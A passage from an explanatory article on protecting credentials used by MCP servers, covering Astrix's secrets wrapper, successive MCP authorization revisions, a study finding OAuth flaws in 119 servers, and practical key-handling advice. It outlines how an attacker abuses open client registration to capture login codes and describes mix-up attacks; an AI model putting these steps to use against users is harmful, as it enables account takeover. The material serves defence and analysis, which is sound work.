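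At launch the wrapper supported only AWS Secrets Manager. In April 2026 the instructions still listed HashiCorp, Azure and Google vaults as "planned", although another passage described the tool as working with all four. The example in the instructions downloads the wrapper directly from Astrix's GitHub repository without specifying a version, and a leftover note beside it reads "TODO - Change". Anyone who gained control of that repository could alter the wrapper and collect the secrets of users who then downloaded it. The example above therefore specifies a version.

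In the press release, Katz lists three recommendations for organisations: fetch credentials at runtime, give non-human identities only the access they need, and monitor their use for anything unusual. The wrapper does only the first. Restricting access probably does more to limit the damage from a theft, since a thief can do little with a narrow token, however it was stored. Monitoring works best when each server has its own key, because if several programs share one, the upstream service's logs may not show which of them made an unusual request.

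### How the protocol's rules changed

MCP's maintainers have worked on how clients prove to remote servers that they may connect, which is a different part of the problem. The first version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) left authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol and let clients and servers negotiate their own methods.

In March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added an optional authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth. It also recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client automatically registers itself with a server it has never used before. The maintainers reasoned that a client can't know every possible server in advance and that registering by hand would be tiresome for users.

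The next revision, in June, bound each token to a named server by requiring clients to state which server they wanted it for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also had a dedicated authorisation server sign users in and issue the tokens, so MCP servers no longer had to (Parecki, 2025).

In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes a short file with the client's name and the addresses where an authorisation server may send the result of a login. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, the server must check that the file gives that web address as the client's ID and lists the address where the server will send the login result.

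The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic client registration in favour of these documents and tightened the checks on who issued a login response. The tighter checks address "mix-up" attacks, in which a malicious authorisation server tricks a client into handing over a login code that an honest server issued. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that such attacks are more common in MCP because one client often deals with many servers. Clients must compare the issuer's name in the response with the one they recorded at the start, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But authorisation servers don't yet have to include the name, so clients can compare it only when it is present. The maintainers expect to make it compulsory in a later version.

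Dynamic registration is unlikely to be removed before September 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives its earliest removal as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and the first release planned after that date is on 28 September.

None of this was new to OAuth specialists. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the July changes apply practices companies have used for years. The maintainers do not present the changes as a response to Astrix. They had already published the first three versions of the specification when Astrix released its study, and the Model Context Protocol announcement of the July revision credits a year of discussions with implementers.

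These rules don't replace the API key that a local server uses, but they can make it unnecessary if the upstream service runs its own remote MCP server, as GitHub does. The user then signs in through a browser instead of creating a personal access token. The March 2025 rules also described how an independent MCP server could send the user to sign in at another service, keep that service's token, and give the client a separate one. Both approaches require the upstream service to support OAuth.

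### Is OAuth enough?

Switching from static credentials to OAuth removes one kind of risk but can add others. After their census of remote servers, Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | The authorisation server lets strangers register clients with any return address, or accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 115 (96.6%) |
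| Clients on users' machines | The server does not insist on proof that the program redeeming a login code is the one that asked for it, or does not show the user where the code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Login through a second service | The MCP server drops a protection when it passes the user on, or accepts routing information that an attacker has altered | 18 (15.1%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server fails to check return addresses properly, accepts a used code again, or leaves out protection against forged requests | 34 (28.6%) |

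The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, allows a fairly simple attack. The attacker registers a client whose return address is a website they control, then sends the victim a link to the real login page. If the victim signs in and approves the request, the authorisation server sends the login code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can then use the MCP server while posing as the victim.

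The attack needs a victim who follows the link and gives consent, so a flaw on this list does not mean that anyone has broken into the server. The team used its own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. It confirmed all 325 flaws by hand, after rejecting 54 false alarms from its software. It received nine CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, seven of them for the registration flaw.

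The counts for the individual flaw types add up to 335, ten more than the stated total. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that every tested server had a flaw.

How the team chose the 119 servers matters much more. It started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, because it couldn't automate its tests on the others. It then removed duplicates, servers without a login, 573 servers it couldn't test, and seven that completed the login without any action by the user. More than half of the 573 were behind strict company access controls and may well have been better protected than the rest.

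The 119 are therefore about 5% of the OAuth servers, and all of them support dynamic registration, the method that produced the most common flaw. The 1,310 servers that the team set aside at the start did not advertise that method, so the 96.6% may not hold for them. Of all the OAuth servers, 46% advertise dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers often default to it, but they base this on the 1,118 servers, which they had selected for that feature.

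The rate among the 119 is also less surprising given that MCP's maintainers recommended dynamic registration in March 2025. A developer who followed that advice with ordinary software, and put no limits on return addresses, would have introduced the flaw. Zhou and colleagues advise limiting these addresses and moving to Client ID Metadata Documents. An attacker could still publish a document for a malicious client, but only at their own web address, which a careful user might notice on the consent page.

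Zhou and colleagues also want authorisation servers to require PKCE, a safeguard that 81 of the 119 servers did not properly enforce. With PKCE, a client sends a scrambled version of a one-time secret when it requests a login, and must reveal the original to redeem the code. This prevents someone who intercepts the code from a genuine login from redeeming it. The paper overstates the benefit of PKCE in suggesting that it would fix the most common flaw. By the paper's own counts, the registration flaw is more common, and PKCE wouldn't stop an attacker from exploiting it, because an attacker who writes the login link can supply their own secret.

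Poor OAuth implementations are common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, 97 of which had failed to address at least one known threat. Their own results are a good reason to test an OAuth server before trusting it, but they don't show that static keys are safer, because the team didn't test the 2,312 servers that used static tokens or API keys.

### When the upstream service offers only API keys

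OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, ranks "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure" first in its MCP Top 10. Server developers can't always avoid that risk by choosing OAuth, because some upstream services don't support it, as Trail of Bits noted. Developers, users and organisations can still do a good deal to make the key harder to steal and less useful to a thief.

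A server's author decides how the key reaches the program. Adobe's *Protecting secrets*, a guide for developers, advises against passing keys as arguments that the language model can see and against writing them to logs. A server that accepts its key through a tool call, as the Figma server that Trail of Bits examined did, breaks the first rule and can easily lead to breaking the second, since applications often save their conversations. The author can have the server read the key from the operating system's credential store or a vault, as well as from an environment variable. It also helps to list the permissions each tool needs, because without a list, a user who wants the server to work will be tempted to grant everything.

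Adobe also recommends a documented process for replacing keys that doesn't disrupt unrelated parts of the system. For an MCP server, this could mean rereading the key after the upstream service rejects it, so the user doesn't have to restart the application.

Users have the most control when they create the key. They can make a separate one for each server, choose read-only access if the service offers it, and set an expiry date. For a paid service, such as a search engine, a spending limit caps the bill a thief can run up. Users can keep the key in the credential store built into Windows or macOS and start the server through a small script that fetches it. This works much like Astrix's wrapper but doesn't require an AWS account, and it has the same weakness once the server is running. Removing an unused server from the configuration file leaves its key working, so the user also needs to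 delete the key at the upstream service.

An organisation can keep the upstream key off its employees' machines by running the MCP server centrally, storing the key in a vault, and having employees sign in to the server with OAuth. Malware on an employee's laptop might then steal a token for that one MCP server, but not the upstream key. When someone leaves, the organisation can also revoke their access without replacing the key for everyone else.

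In this arrangement, the upstream service receives the same key whoever makes the request, so it can't apply different permissions to different employees. The central MCP server has to do that instead, and record who asked for what. If it doesn't limit permissions, every employee who can sign in gets all the access the key allows, and a flaw in the server's OAuth login could give an outsider the same access.

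Large customers can also press the upstream service to support OAuth, or at least to issue keys with narrow permissions and expiry dates. Only the upstream service can limit what a stolen key can do. The developer of an MCP server can hide a dangerous tool from the model, but this doesn't change the key's permissions.
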